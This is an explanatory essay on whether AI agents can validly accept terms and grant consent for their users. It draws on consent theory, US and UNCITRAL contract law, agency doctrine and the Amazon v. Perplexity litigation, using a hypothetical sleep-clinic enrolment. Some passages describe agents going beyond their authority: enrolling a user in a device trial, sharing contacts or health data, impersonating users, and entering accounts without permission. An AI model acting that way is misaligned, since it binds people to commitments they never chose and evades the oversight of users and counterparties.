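# Delegated consent: whether an AI agent can accept terms and grant permissions for its user

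## What it means for an AI agent to consent for someone

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task for a person, the user (lawyers say "the principal"), by taking actions such as clicking, signing up, paying or sending data. Many such tasks involve a request for agreement, for example to a shop's terms of sale, a website's cookies or treatment at a clinic. If the agent agrees and the user never made that particular decision, the agent has given *delegated consent*. The counterparty is the firm, clinic or individual who asks for the consent and relies on it.

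According to *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for a formal model of agents' consent, AI agents already commit their users to an online service's terms by calling that service. Authentication establishes whether the agent may use a given function of the service, but not whether anyone has agreed to the terms. Terms also change, and an agent that keeps working under an old version adds to its user's legal exposure without anyone noticing.

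### Why people hand consent over

The usual explanation is that hardly anyone reads the terms anyway. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* (Pasquale and Carter, 2025) cites a 2014 study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, which suggested that only 0.2 percent of people buying software opened the licence agreement for even one second. In 2008 McDonald and Cranor estimated that a person would need about forty minutes a day to read privacy policies. A Guardian journalist tried it in 2015 and spent eight hours in one week skimming thirty-three documents.

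Those figures describe human readers from a decade or more ago. An agent can read a privacy policy in seconds, so reading time is no longer much of an obstacle for anyone who has an agent. Someone still has to decide whether the terms are acceptable. Pasquale and Carter suspect that people will delegate that decision too, even if firms cut their terms to a few paragraphs. That is a forecast, though a believable one. Corren's work on the "consent burden" gives a different kind of reason for delegating, which is that consent mechanisms are presented as empowering individuals but shift burdens onto them from firms. If so, a person who delegates is getting rid of a chore that firms had pushed onto her.

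*Should I Agree?* (Nissen, Neumann and colleagues, 2019) offers some direct evidence that people like the idea of delegating consent. In 2018 the researchers put an arcade machine in a pavilion at an Edinburgh festival for three weeks. Players saw a screen of terms and conditions, then were shown how long they had spent on it. They then read three privacy scenarios and chose whom they would trust to make each decision, with options including friends, experts, groups, AI and "Myself". The machine logged 1,749 interactions, some of them from people who played repeatedly for the sweets it dispensed, until the researchers removed the sweets. The team used reading times to filter out people who were just pressing buttons, which left 565 users. They found substantial interest in delegating, with preferences that varied by scenario. But these were festival visitors answering hypothetical questions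 in a game, years before anyone could buy an agent to consent for them.

### Ana and the sleep clinic

Ana sleeps badly. One morning she tells her AI agent to enrol her with an online sleep clinic, and gets on with her day. On the clinic's website the agent meets four requests:

- (a) terms of service with an arbitration clause, under which Ana would take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and with a subscription that renews automatically;
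- (b) a request to share her health data with the clinic's partners;
- (c) a request for access to the contacts on her phone;
- (d) a consent form for a trial of a brain-stimulation device.

Ana had none of these in mind when she gave the instruction. She could have guessed that a clinic has some sort of terms, but she was unlikely to guess that it was recruiting for a trial.

### What consent does

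Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, starts with an example in which someone late for a flight asks to borrow a friend's car, and the friend agrees. By consenting, the friend removes the duty the borrower owed them not to take the car. Philosophers call this ability to change duties directly, by an exercise of will, a *normative power*. Promising is another normative power, but it creates a duty instead of removing one.

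Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (IEEE Computer Society, 2018) quotes a list of what ordinary acts become without it: sex becomes assault, borrowing a car becomes theft, and surgery becomes battery. The legal scholar Heidi Hurd calls this effect "moral magic", a phrase Solove (2024) applies to privacy law in *Murky Consent*.

Consent releases people only from duties they owe to the person who consents, so borrowing a friend's car with permission can still be wrong if the friend's family badly needs it. Some writers find even this limited power puzzling. Hurtig argues that reasons for and against an act exist before anyone consents to it, so it is hard to see how consenting could add to them or subtract from them. Renzo's explanation of why people have this power suggests a reply. The power lets people pursue their plans, such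 as having surgery or getting a neighbour to come in and water the plants, without being wronged. It also serves the person who receives the consent, who needs a fair chance to avoid doing wrong.

So if the agent's "yes" to request (d) counts as Ana's consent, the clinic may fit her with the device. Otherwise, doing so wrongs her, even if the clinic's paperwork is complete. Renzo adds a constraint that applies to all four requests. Nobody can waive a duty owed to somebody else "absent delegation or other forms of authorization". Delegated consent falls under that exception, since the agent purports to waive duties that the clinic owes to Ana. The constraint is also a problem for request (c), because Ana's friends have claims over their own phone numbers, and neither she nor her agent can waive those claims unless the friends have authorised her.

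### When consent is valid

*Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) distinguishes assent, which is mere acquiescence, from valid consent, which makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person. The law protects minimal standards of voluntariness, knowledge and capacity, so threats, fraud or incapacity can each undo an agreement. Courts mostly treat consent as either valid or invalid, but its moral weight comes in degrees. A person's "yes" should count for less if she understood less or had fewer alternatives.

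These standards assume that the same person understands the proposal and agrees to it. With an agent, that may not be true. Ana's agent may have parsed every line of the arbitration clause while Ana does not know the clause exists. Delegated consent could be better informed than almost anything people click on themselves if the agent's knowledge counts as Ana's, but if she must have the knowledge herself, it is worse than careless clicking, because a careless clicker at least saw the box. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a strict version of this personal requirement, in which the person consenting must believe she is granting consent, intend to grant it, and pay adequate attention while doing so. Ana meets none of these conditions for any of the four requests at the moment of the click.

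Most people clicking "I agree" for themselves would struggle to meet that standard too. Levinson and Pozen observe that fields which need consent in large volumes, including digital contracting, face strong pressure to lower their standards for it. So it matters what we compare the agent's acceptance of request (a) with. It looks poor compared with Ana taking the time to read the terms carefully, but it may look fine compared with what she would really have done, which is scroll to the bottom and click. Comparing the agent with Ana's likely behavior does less to justify accepting request (d), because people do tend to stop and ask questions about a brain-stimulation trial.

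### Mental state, communication, or both

People dispute not only the validity of consent but also what a person has to do to consent at all. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three accounts of the latter.

On the *attitudinalist* account, consent is a state of mind, such as privately waiving one's claim, and telling the other person only reports it. Renzo, who defends a relative of this account, imagines a parent watching through a security camera as an estranged son reaches for money in the parent's car. The parent doesn't want the son to be a thief, and silently consents. Renzo thinks this consent works, but admits that many readers will disagree. In Ana's case, the account seems to rule out delegated consent, because the agent's click reports a waiver that nobody made. A defender can reply that Ana made the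 waiver earlier, perhaps by thinking something like "and I accept whatever the clinic needs" when she gave her instruction. Her consent would then extend only to what that thought covered. It could plausibly have covered (a), but it is doubtful that it covered (b) or (c), and it would be a stretch to say she had thought anything relevant to (d).

The *communicationist* account identifies consent with an outward act towards the other party. This seems to suit software better, since a click is an outward act, but it is unclear whose act it is. Renzo, following the philosopher Paul Grice, describes communication as involving a speaker and a listener who cooperate and mean their signals to be taken in a certain way. Ana doesn't know about the click, so she means nothing by it. Either her instruction and the click together form one act of hers, as with a letter she hands to a courier, or the agent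 is the speaker, and we need an explanation of how one party's words can waive another party's claims. The legal view that every click by the agent is the user's own act avoids the need for that explanation.

The third, *hybrid* account requires both a mental act and an outward one. As Renzo describes them, many philosophers on the communication side already hold something close to it, because they require a mental waiver as well as a signal. On this account, if an agent clicks while Ana is not thinking about the matter, the mental act is missing unless her earlier thought can supply it.

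Apeiron and colleagues adopt the hybrid account for software agents, though in their working model the outward act puts the consent in force whether or not it was sincere. In one of their examples, which helps the case for delegation, a parent tells a child that the child may take the car, and then falls asleep. The consent still holds, although the parent is no longer thinking about it. So Ana need not have the clinic in mind at the moment of the click. In the same model, though, consent is specific to one receiver, action and goal, and changing any of them requires new consent. Unlike the parent, who had the drive in mind while awake, Ana never had the trial in mind, so the example supports a *standing authorisation* (permission given once, in advance, for a class of later decisions) only as far as she settled the matter beforehand.

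Two thought experiments that Renzo discusses suggest that an agent would not have Ana's consent just because it had worked out what she wants. In the first, a device infallibly reads desires. If it shows that a friend would like you to have their car, you still have to wait, because the friend may decide against it. If a device instead detected the waiver itself, you could take the car once it lit up. In the second, which Renzo takes from Mollie Gerver, a hurricane threatens a porch while the owner is abroad, and a neighbour, Katya, infers that he would let her onto his land to reinforce it. Renzo allows that Katya may well be right to go ahead, but he denies that she has consent, because she would have drawn the same inference if the owner had decided, on a whim, to refuse.

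An agent that has learned Ana's tastes resembles the desire reader and Katya more than the waiver detector. This is a real difficulty for the view that correctly predicting the user's choice is enough. It isn't decisive, because the porch owner never asked Katya to guess for him. If he had said "do whatever you think I'd want", she would have had an earlier exercise of his will to act on.

If her agent's click is not Ana's consent, a clinic that trusts it in good faith may wrong her without any way of knowing. Renzo holds that someone who intentionally misleads others into thinking she has consented forfeits her claim, so they do not wrong her by acting on that belief. This does not apply to Ana, because she has misled nobody.

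### Two consents, often mistaken for one

Ana gave a consent from user to agent when she let the agent use her accounts and act in her name. When the agent accepted the clinic's requests, it gave a separate consent, from agent to counterparty. Either consent can be sound while the other fails. Ana's permission to the agent may be sound, but accepting the trial may fall outside its *scope*, the set of acts it covers. Or the clinic's terms may be harmless, but Ana may have switched the agent on under a false impression of what it does.

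Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, use terms from contract law for the three parties: Ana is the delegator, the agent is the delegate, and the clinic is the obligee. The terms fit only loosely, because a delegator in contract law passes on a duty to perform, while Ana is passing on a power to release. Their model of the user's grant is still useful because it makes the grant bounded and conditional. The grant can expire, hold only on a company network, or let an agent edit proposals but not budgets. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) likewise treats a user's access to websites as her own entitlement so long as the agent stays within the scope she authorised.

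Websites often can't detect that there are two consents because, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents frequently impersonate their users, for instance by operating the user's browser. Whether agents must identify themselves is already in litigation. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its Comet agent disguised automated browsing as human activity, which Perplexity disputes. The paper describes a remedy, an access token that identifies both the user who delegated and the agent that acts. The clinic could learn from such a token that Ana had appointed an agent, but not whether she had authorised it to give up her right to go to court, unless the token also listed what the agent may accept.

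*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that existing models treat consent as a single event between an individual and a service, for a stated purpose. But agents work in many steps and with other agents. Even an agent booking a restaurant may pass the user's address to a provider. If the user revokes her consent halfway through a task, another agent may keep acting on it, and the recipients may have already stored her data.

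### How much the agent decides

"Ana delegated it" can describe different arrangements. She might read the clinic's terms, decide to accept them, and leave the agent to tick the box. This raises little philosophical trouble, because the consent is hers and the agent only carries it out. Or she might set a rule, such as "never share my health data outside the clinic", which the agent applies to request (b). The rule is Ana's, but applying it can take interpretation. For example, the agent may have to decide whether a laboratory that analyses the clinic's sleep recordings counts as outside the clinic. Or she might say "enrol me and deal with the paperwork", which leaves the agent to use its own judgment on all four requests.

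Published classifications mostly sort by how much the person has to do at the time, which is different from how much discretion the tool has. *Automating privacy decisions* (Morel and Fischer-Hübner, 2023) distinguishes manual, semi-automated and fully automated decisions. *Automated Informed Consent* (Andreotta and Lundgren, 2024) has a reject-all option, a semi-automated one and a fully automated one that may use machine learning. A reject-all tool runs with nobody present but has no discretion, because its user settled every case in advance. An assistant that recommends an answer and waits for *confirmation* (the user's own approval of one particular act) is only semi-automated, but a user who approves everything it suggests has left the judgment to it.

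Kortesniemi and Kremer (2018), in *Recommendations and Automation in the Consenting Process*, concluded that fully automated consent is difficult under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Morel and Fischer-Hübner agree, because the GDPR requires a clear statement or affirmative action from the person. That obstacle applies equally to tools that consent by a simple rule and tools that consent by their own judgment. Refusing is easier because the GDPR expressly allows people to object to some uses of their data by automated means.

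*When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes four levels of delegation, from an agent that fills a shopping cart and waits for a "yes" to one that compares, books and pays across several services. It concludes that a person consents at every level, because in European law the agent has no will of its own and is a means of expressing someone else's. That fits an agent that ticks a box on Ana's instruction. It fits less well when she has told the agent to deal with the paperwork, because she wanted to sleep better and get the forms out of the way, and had no view about arbitration for the click to express.

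## The view that the agent's click is the user's own act

Ana had no view about arbitration when her agent accepted the clinic's terms. People who hold that the agent's click is the user's own act can still think the terms bind her. They rely on *attribution*, a legal rule that treats an automated system's actions as those of the person who uses it. The rule underlies the main American statutes on electronic contracts and a recent United Nations model law, and in 2026 firms began writing it into their terms.

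### The case for attribution

Ana gets her enrolment without filling in the forms. If her agent's acts count as hers when they get her something she wants, she can hardly disown them when the agent accepts a term she dislikes. Otherwise she would have an option that other customers lack. Her agent could book a non-refundable flight, and she could wait a week to see whether a cheaper seat turned up before deciding whether the booking was hers.

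The clinic sees only a completed form. It can't inspect the instruction behind the click and may not know there was one. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026), an article from a British law firm, argues that attributing the click to the user is fair for this reason. Merchants can't tell whether a customer uses AI, whereas users choose what to use it for, so the article concludes that users should carry the risk.

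The contract cannot bind the agent itself, because the agent has no legal identity. If the contract did not bind Ana, it would bind nobody on her side, and that could hurt her too. *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*, from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, gives the example of an agent that negotiates a better price for a subscription. The deal is worth much less to the user if the seller can back out.

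Cripps adds that users have full control over what they use AI for. But this doesn't give them full control over what the AI then does, and the same article warns that AI systems frequently hallucinate and may misreport the terms they summarise. Still, the argument only requires that Ana had more control than the clinic. She could have asked to see the terms before the agent accepted them, while the clinic had no way of making her agent ask. The company that built the agent has more control over its behaviour than either of them, but defenders can answer that Ana and the company should sort that out, and that it gives the clinic no reason to doubt its contract.

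### What the American statutes provide

Most US states base their electronic contract law on the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, New York is the only state that has not adopted it. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without an individual's review. The official comments describe such an agent as a tool. Under them, a person who uses a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own.

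The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. They foresaw that AI might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to read the definition accordingly. Consumer Reports thinks the definition describes agents built on large language models perfectly. The wording does cover them, but the reasoning about tools applies less well, because Ana uses her agent so that it will make choices she would otherwise have to make.

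Section 14 of UETA governs automated transactions. Under its first paragraph, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". Massachusetts enacted this paragraph in the same words (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*). Ana's case falls under it because the comments to UETA also treat a website that takes orders as an electronic agent. Under the second paragraph, a person can form a contract with an electronic agent, for instance by doing something she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal. The third paragraph leaves the terms of the contract to other law.

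So Ana cannot escape the contract just because nobody on her side looked at it. The comments add that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". This fits one of their own examples, a carmaker whose computer orders parts within limits someone programmed in advance. But Ana programmed nothing, so any intention of hers has to come from her use of the agent, and that use shows that she wanted to enrol.

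Section 14 deals with whether a contract can form, while section 9 makes a record or signature attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". That wording alone doesn't establish that an agent's click is the user's act, but the comments say that a person's actions include those of her electronic agent, just as they include those of an employee who types her name on an order with her authority. The prefatory note says that the actions of machines will bind their users, but also that the statute leaves attribution to outside law. These statements are compatible if outside law already treats the user of a machine as the author of what it does, as the drafters evidently believed.

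Even after a signature is attributed to a person, she may show that it is invalid because of fraud, forgery or some other reason. UETA's right to undo errors helps Ana less, because it covers an individual's own mistakes, not her agent's.

The federal E-SIGN Act covers this more briefly. Nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (Justia). That provision does not explain when an action is attributable, so a court would have to look to other law. Both statutes also define an electronic signature as something a person adopts with "intent to sign" (GovInfo). Ana never formed that intention about any of the clinic's documents, so it again has to come from her decision to use the agent.

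Neither statute helps the clinic much with request (d), the trial of the brain-stimulation device. UETA applies only to transactions in business, commercial or governmental affairs. E-SIGN leaves legal requirements unchanged, except requirements that something be written, signed or on paper (U.S. Code, 2011). If the law requires a trial participant to understand the risks, her agent's signature doesn't remove that requirement.

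### The UNCITRAL model law and unexpected output

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting with a guide for legislators. The commission adopted the model law in July 2024, and it has force only where a state enacts it. The model law expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, whose output nobody can predict with certainty in a particular case.

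Article 5 resembles section 14 of UETA in that the absence of human review is not, by itself, a reason to refuse to enforce a contract. Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on determines whose action the system's action is. Otherwise the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited, as well as the nature of the contract and the customs of the trade. That person need not know about the system's individual operations, and her actual state of mind doesn't matter. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution.

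The click is probably attributable to Ana because she deployed the agent and benefits from the enrolment, even though the AI company controls more of the parameters. UNCITRAL's earlier texts assumed that a contracting party ran her own system or had someone run it for her. The new text also covers parties who use other people's systems and have little control over them. It does not affect any claim Ana may have against the company.

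Attribution in this sense only links an output to a person instead of to the machine, and other rules determine liability and other legal consequences. The working group considered a further rule that would have let courts infer a user's state of mind from the design of the system and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. That would have come close to UETA's comment that intention flows from programming and use. UNCITRAL decided against the rule, largely because legal requirements and circumstances vary so much, and left the matter to judges.

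States may also enact an optional article 8, under which the counterparty may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or ought to have known, that she did not expect it. UNCITRAL's drafting discussions described such actions as ones where the user would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had she known from the outset.

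Request (a) probably fails the first condition, because Ana could have expected a clinic to have standard terms, perhaps including an arbitration clause. Request (d) probably meets it. The second condition is harder to meet. A clinic that believes a patient filled in the consent form herself has little reason to suspect that the form surprised her. It has more reason if it knows that an agent signed, so article 8 would protect Ana better if her agent identified itself.

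Article 8 also applies only "unless otherwise agreed by the parties". A sentence in the clinic's terms could therefore remove Ana's protection against what she did not expect, and her agent could accept that sentence with the rest. Consumer law, which the model law leaves in force, might stop the clinic from doing this. The freedom to agree otherwise makes more sense between businesses, and *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms that firms could adopt.

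### Where the assent is

Attributing a click to someone does not settle what she agreed to. In *Specht v. Netscape*, a US appeals court considered in 2002 whether people who had themselves clicked to download software had agreed to arbitrate. Docusign's *eSignatures and Transactions in the U.S* notes that the court found that clicking "yes" in that context did not show assent to the licence terms.

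When a user delegates a purchase to an agent, it is also unclear which act should count as the user's assent. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, points out that an ordinary online shopper sees the product, is shown the terms and clicks in one sitting. Someone who delegates may give a broad instruction weeks before the agent picks a seller, and may never see the checkout page. The user's assent could lie in that instruction, a standing setting, a confirmation given in the chat, the agent's click or the payment authorisation. Patel, a lawyer at the American firm FBT Gibbons, advises companies to choose one of these deliberately and design the system around it.

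If the assent lies in Ana's instruction, it is clearly hers, but she gave it before she had seen any terms, so she assented at most to whatever terms the clinic might have. The clinic could change them before the agent arrived. If the assent lies in the click, the terms are definite but Ana isn't there. Patel gives the example of a household agent that buys an equivalent replacement for a product, on terms that turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. The more the agent chooses for itself, the harder it is to regard the click as merely carrying out what the user had already agreed to.

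This matters for the arbitration clause because of the rules on notice. Cripps explains that the seller must have given the customer a fair chance to see the terms, though she need not have read or understood them. UETA's drafters make a similar assumption in their example of a binding click, where the user could see the conditions first. The clinic can argue that it displayed the clause to its visitor, who in law was Ana, but a tool can't receive notice for its owner. Defenders of this view could reply that Ana had her chance, since she could have opened the clinic's website before giving the instruction, as Cripps advises prudent users to do. Or they could treat what the agent read as something Ana knew. The law often does this with human representatives, but applying that rule here would mean no longer treating the agent as a tool.

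Patel thinks a user's absence gives the user a better argument against the terms than ordinary online shoppers have. Courts can refuse to enforce terms that are *unconscionable*, which they judge partly by how the agreement was made. Companies usually reply that the customer could have reviewed the terms and chose to proceed. That reply is weaker if the user was "structurally absent" from the page where the terms appeared. Patel still expects courts to be reluctant to refuse enforcement, because an agent's acceptance doesn't make the terms any harsher. Companies could add that Ana chose to be absent. It would be odd if using an agent protected her more than clicking without looking at the terms.

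Neither Patel nor Cripps cites a court ruling on terms that an AI agent accepted. Both reason from general contract law, so their conclusions about such cases are predictions. The outcome of a dispute may depend heavily on the records. Patel recommends keeping a timestamped copy of the terms in force, and a log that separates the user's instruction from the system's inferences, the merchant's display and the agent's acceptance. Where the purchase happens also matters, because a merchant that sends the agent through its own checkout page can more easily show that it presented its terms than one that takes the order through a direct software connection.

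### Attribution by contract

Firms can attribute an agent's acts to the user in their terms, without waiting for the courts. The American retailer Target did so in March 2026, before launching a shopping assistant that runs on Google's Gemini. Under the terms, quoted in Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, purchases made by an agent that the customer has authorised to act for her are "considered transactions authorized by you". Futurism's *Damaged Goods* takes this to mean that the customer pays even if the agent buys the wrong item, or a far more expensive version of the right one.

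ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, has recorded some of the surrounding clauses. Target does not guarantee that an agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances". The customer is responsible for reviewing what her agent does and must promptly report any activity "you believe is unauthorized". She may revoke the agent's access at any time through her account settings.

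These clauses are hard to reconcile, because if every purchase by the agent counts as authorised, it is unclear what unauthorised activity would be left to report. Target may mean only activity by someone who has stolen the customer's login, or it may also mean purchases by an agent that went beyond its instructions. On the second reading, the terms are more lenient than the press coverage suggests. Thubron reports that a Target spokesperson told Business Insider the usual return policy applies to these purchases. That policy solves most of the problem when the purchase is an unwanted toaster, but Ana could not return a brain-stimulation session or get her health data back from everyone who had received it.

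The Blaze (2026) reports that Wells Fargo and Citi similarly hold customers who let an agent into their accounts responsible for its mistakes. It also cites a late October Axios report that US banks had found traces of AI agents in customers' accounts. Many of the agents seemed to have valid login details from the customers, but others appeared to have got in without permission. The case for attributing an agent's acts to the customer covers only the first group, because customers in the second neither put the agent to work nor benefited from it.

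The Blaze reports that Amazon and Kohl's have instead turned to blocking outside agents, and that United Airlines has blocked unauthorised ones from booking flights. This somewhat weakens Cripps' claim that merchants cannot tell whether a customer uses AI, although the blocking presumably misses some agents.

An attribution clause is not always enough to bind the user. If Ana opened her Target account herself, she accepted the clause in the ordinary way, probably without reading it. If her agent opened the account, the clause binds her only if the agent's click was binding without it, and Target must rely on the general law to establish that.

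### Being bound and having consented

If a court holds Ana to the arbitration clause, it decides who bears the consequences of the click without necessarily finding that she consented. The law may likewise make a dog's owner pay for what the dog breaks, even if she never permitted the damage. Valid consent depends on what the person understood and chose, but UNCITRAL's rule attributes an action to the user regardless of either.

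The difference is small for request (a), where the dispute is mostly about who should bear a loss, but large for request (d). If the clinic relies on the agent's signature and fits the device, Ana will complain that it did something to her body that she had not agreed to. Telling her that the signature counts as hers doesn't answer that complaint.

Defenders can reply that attribution was never meant to answer this objection. It identifies the parties, and other law, including the law of mistake and consumer law, can then protect them. UNCITRAL takes this position. It is hard to fault, but accepting it means giving up any claim that the agent's click amounts to consent.

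A bolder reply is that Ana did consent, by accepting a risk. She knew that clinics have terms and that her agent would deal with them, and she chose not to look at them. People who click "agree" on forms they haven't read do much the same, and Cripps closes by asking who reads terms and conditions. If their agreement counts, it is hard to see why hers should not, and anyone who rejects both must also reject most consumer contracts.

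But accepting a risk is different from permitting the thing risked. Someone who lends her car to a careless friend accepts that it may come back with a dent, but she hasn't given the friend permission to dent it. The reply also covers only the risks Ana had reason to foresee. These include standard terms and possibly some sharing of her data, but nothing in "enrol me with a sleep clinic" gave her reason to expect a device trial. A general warning like Target's, that an agent may not act as intended, doesn't help much, because she can't tell from it what she might end up agreeing to.

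Defenders can also appeal to Renzo's point about giving people who receive consent a fair chance to avoid doing wrong. If the click counts as the user's own act, those people can rely on it. That may well excuse a shop that shipped an order in good faith. The clinic has less of an excuse, because it had to meet Ana to fit the device and could have asked her then.

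## The view that the agent is a representative with limited authority

Some writers think an AI agent's click binds the user if the user gave it authority for that sort of decision, and otherwise generally doesn't. They think of the agent much as one would a company's purchasing clerk, who can commit the company to buying a pallet of printer paper. If she signs a contract to sell its head office, the company can normally refuse to honor it, because she wasn't given authority to sell buildings.

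On this view, Ana's instruction gave her agent authority to accept (a), or at least the ordinary parts of it, because nobody can enrol with a clinic without accepting some terms. It gave the agent no authority to enter her in a trial. Under a rule that attributes every click to Ana, the click that entered her in the trial would count as hers, and only some other law could undo it.

On this view, users also cannot back out of a deal merely because they regret it. What Ana said and did beforehand sets the limits of her agent's authority, so she is bound by any booking within them. She can reduce her risk by wording her instruction narrowly, and the clinic can reduce its own by asking for proof of authority before it relies on an agent for anything unusual.

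According to Rida, European law already works roughly like this. If a representative acts outside her powers, the act is generally unenforceable against the person she represents, unless the counterparty can show apparent authority. Claims for the loss are then made against the tool's provider, in contract or under product liability rules that now expressly cover software.

### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

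*Actual authority* is the authority the user gave the agent. It includes whatever a sensible representative would understand the instruction to cover, even if the user didn't spell it out. Ana's instruction plausibly covers accepting the clinic's standard terms, and perhaps sharing her data with a laboratory the clinic needs for her treatment. It doesn't plausibly cover handing over her contacts or enrolling her in the trial.

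*Apparent authority* is authority that a counterparty may reasonably infer from the user's conduct, even if she never granted it. If Ana had emailed the clinic to say that her assistant would handle everything, the clinic could hold her to standard terms that she had privately told the agent to refuse. The appearance has to come from her, because an agent can't give itself authority by claiming it. But the clinic could hardly infer from the email that she wanted an experimental device.

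This doctrine fits badly when an agent operates the user's browser as if it were the user. The clinic thinks Ana filled in the form herself, so it infers nothing about an agent's authority. To protect the clinic's mistaken belief, a court would need some other ground, such as the attribution statutes. So the view works properly only if agents identify themselves.

*Ratification* is the user's later adoption of an act the agent had no authority to do. Ana ratifies her entry into the trial if she learns about it, understands what it involves and tells the clinic to go ahead. People can also ratify by conduct, for instance by continuing to use a subscription after they discover it. They generally have to accept or reject the whole transaction, so Ana couldn't keep her treatment plan and strike out the arbitration clause that came with it. Ratification is less useful for interventions on the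 body. If the clinic fits the device on Monday and Ana approves on Wednesday, she may have given up her right to sue, but the clinic still didn't have her permission on Monday.

A human representative also owes duties to the person she represents. The duty of *loyalty* requires her to act in that person's interest, not her own or anyone else's, so Ana's agent should not agree to share her health data to earn its developer a commission. The duty of *care* requires competence, so Ana's agent should notice the automatic renewal. The duty of *obedience* requires the representative to follow lawful instructions. If Ana had said "nothing experimental", her agent would have had to refuse the trial even if it thought the device would help her.

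### The delegation principle

The authority Ana gives her agent is of little use if the clinic's website refuses to deal with the agent. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Cameron Pattison, Seth Lazar and four co-authors argue that websites should ordinarily have to accept users' agents. Under their *delegation principle*, anyone entitled to use a service may use it through an authenticated agent, with a "strong presumption against that access being blocked". The agent needs no entitlement of its own because the user is exercising hers through it.

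They support the principle by comparing an agent to a browser and to a surrogate who makes decisions for a patient. They argue that a website shouldn't make access depend on which browser a visitor prefers, and that anyone who blocks a surrogate blocks the patient's own exercise of authority. The comparisons conflict over discretion, because a browser has none and a surrogate is appointed to use it. The question of how far authority extends therefore arises only for the surrogate. The browser comparison helps to show that there are no grounds for a website to refuse the agent, but only the surrogate comparison helps to explain why the agent must keep to what the user authorised.

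Websites often forbid customers to share an account with a friend, and it isn't obvious why software should be treated better. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets something he would otherwise have to pay for, while an agent was never going to be a customer. They are right about the agent, but its developer may gain something, such as information about what people buy. They partly address this by holding that an agent wrongs its user if it collects training data for its developer while working for the user.

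An agent can also use an entitlement much more heavily than a person can. Platforms report that an agent answering a single query may generate twenty times the traffic of a human user. If a platform set its prices for human customers, an agent may take more than its user paid for, even if it uses only the entitlements she has.

The paper accepts that a platform may restrict agents to deal with concrete risks, such as server load, fraud or harm to other people's privacy, if it uses the least restrictive means. It rejects restrictions meant to lock in customers' data or protect the platform's competitive position, and doubts that lost advertising revenue is a good enough reason.

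Some entitlements don't pass to a delegate. Ana's driving licence doesn't let anyone else drive, because the state gave it to her after testing her own ability. The delegation principle concerns access to content and services, where it usually matters little who does the clicking. It would allow Ana's agent to access the clinic's website, but showing that the agent may do everything there that Ana could do herself would take a further argument.

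### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the main legal test so far of whether a user's permission is enough to let an AI agent into a site whose owner has barred it. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter the Amazon store. Comet's assistant entered anyway, through the accounts of customers who had asked it to shop for them.

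In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court for Northern California, ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. She thought Amazon was likely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the American anti-hacking statute. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the customers' consent made no difference under her reasoning.

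She relied on a 2016 appeal decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which no court had yet applied to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media contacts in one place and caused messages to go out through Facebook to its users' friends. The appeal court held the company liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

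On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set aside the order against Perplexity. Judge Smith (2026) writes in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and that "whoever" refers to people. The assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity itself did not access Amazon's computers either, because the browser runs on the customer's machine and fetches Amazon's pages. The assistant then sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The judges concluded that the customer accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

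Perplexity won because the judges found that it did not access Amazon's computers, so they did not need to decide whether a customer's permission could stand in for Amazon's. Their reasoning also fits the view that the agent's click is the user's own act better than the view that the agent is her representative.

If customers are the ones entering the store, Amazon can still set rules for them through its terms of service, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* lists technical barriers as another option for platforms. It also reports that the judges limited their holding to the evidence before them and worried about exposing individual users to criminal liability.

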